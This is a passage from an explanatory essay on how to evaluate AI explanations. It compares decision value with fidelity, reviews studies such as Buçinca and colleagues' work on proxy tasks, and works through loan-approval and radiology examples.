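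This is what Guo and colleagues' account of uninformed reasoners would suggest. Someone who never learns which answers were right can't find out which explanations accompany wrong ones. But only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues accept that the pattern is only a correlation, but it is still a good reason not to treat the averages as conclusive evidence about explanations.

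### Decision value and fidelity

Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, because those studies measure fidelity, which concerns people's beliefs about the model. Decision value usually depends on their beliefs about the world. A doctor, for example, can normally see the model's prediction but doesn't know whether the patient is ill.

Either score can be high while the other is low. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 scans, and an explanation teaches a doctor to predict its answer for every one, so her fidelity is perfect. If she still can't tell which 20 answers are wrong, she can do no better than follow the classifier, which she could have done without the explanation. The random heatmaps did the reverse, improving decisions without containing any information about how the classifier worked.

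*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from tasks where people predict an AI's answers carry over to decisions they make with its help. Participants saw photographs of meals. In one experiment they predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and in another they made that judgement themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

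People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar meals more than the ingredient lists. Those who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they noticed the AI's mistakes better with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study an explanation that they might ignore when making a decision.

The reversal concerns preference and trust, so it is stronger evidence against asking people which explanation they like than against measuring fidelity. The tasks also differed in what people knew, because those who predicted the AI's answer were told how much fat the meal really contained. Still, the experiments show that a developer can't assume a result from one task will hold for the other.

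Fidelity is a special case of the decision framework in which the state is the model's output, the action is a guess at that output, and the utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The two standards are therefore equivalent when a person's task is to predict the model and all mistakes are equally bad. They nearly coincide in many other decisions about models. For example, a rejected loan applicant deciding whether to work longer hours and reapply needs to know whether the bank's model would accept her with a higher income, which doesn't depend on whether she would repay the loan.

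Even then, the framework is useful because it accounts for what the user gains or loses from a decision. If she values the loan at 1 and avoiding the extra work at 0.3, she should do the work whenever the chance of approval is above 30%. An explanation that only helps her predict decisions about other people would raise her fidelity score without helping her decide. Similarly, a hospital choosing which scans to leave to a classifier would care more about missed cancers than about false alarms, but an ordinary fidelity score counts both equally.

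The best argument for measuring decision value is that explanations are usually meant to improve decisions. A bank that wants loan officers to catch more of its model's mistakes can measure whether explanations help them do so. If they don't, the bank can use the theoretical and human-complementary values to help work out whether the explanation failed or the task left little room for improvement. It can't learn either of these things from a high fidelity score.

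The best argument for fidelity is that people use what they know about a model in decisions that nobody listed in advance. A loan officer who understands that a model relies heavily on how long applicants have held their jobs can use that knowledge when the local factory closes, even if no evaluation included such a case. Greater trust in an accurate model also improves decisions, but it becomes harmful if the model gets worse. Fidelity is also easier to measure, because researchers can always find out what the model would have output but often can't find out which decision was right. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

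People can also want explanations for reasons that a simple utility function omits. A reader of Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that the model rejected a transgender applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer then approves the loan out of fairness. If the utility function counts only repayments, this explanation could have negative value. Another reader points out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a tool that can't justify its answers, even if it is more accurate than she is. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem may be misspecified.

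Developers could put fairness and responsibility into the utility function, but someone would have to decide how many defaults a fairer decision is worth. An applicant contesting a refusal may dispute that choice, and she can't do so without understanding how the bank reached its decision. For loan officers checking hundreds of applications, measuring whether explanations improve their decisions seems the better standard, as long as the study includes a group that sees random explanations. Without that group, the bank could mistake officers' greater trust in its model for a better ability to judge it.
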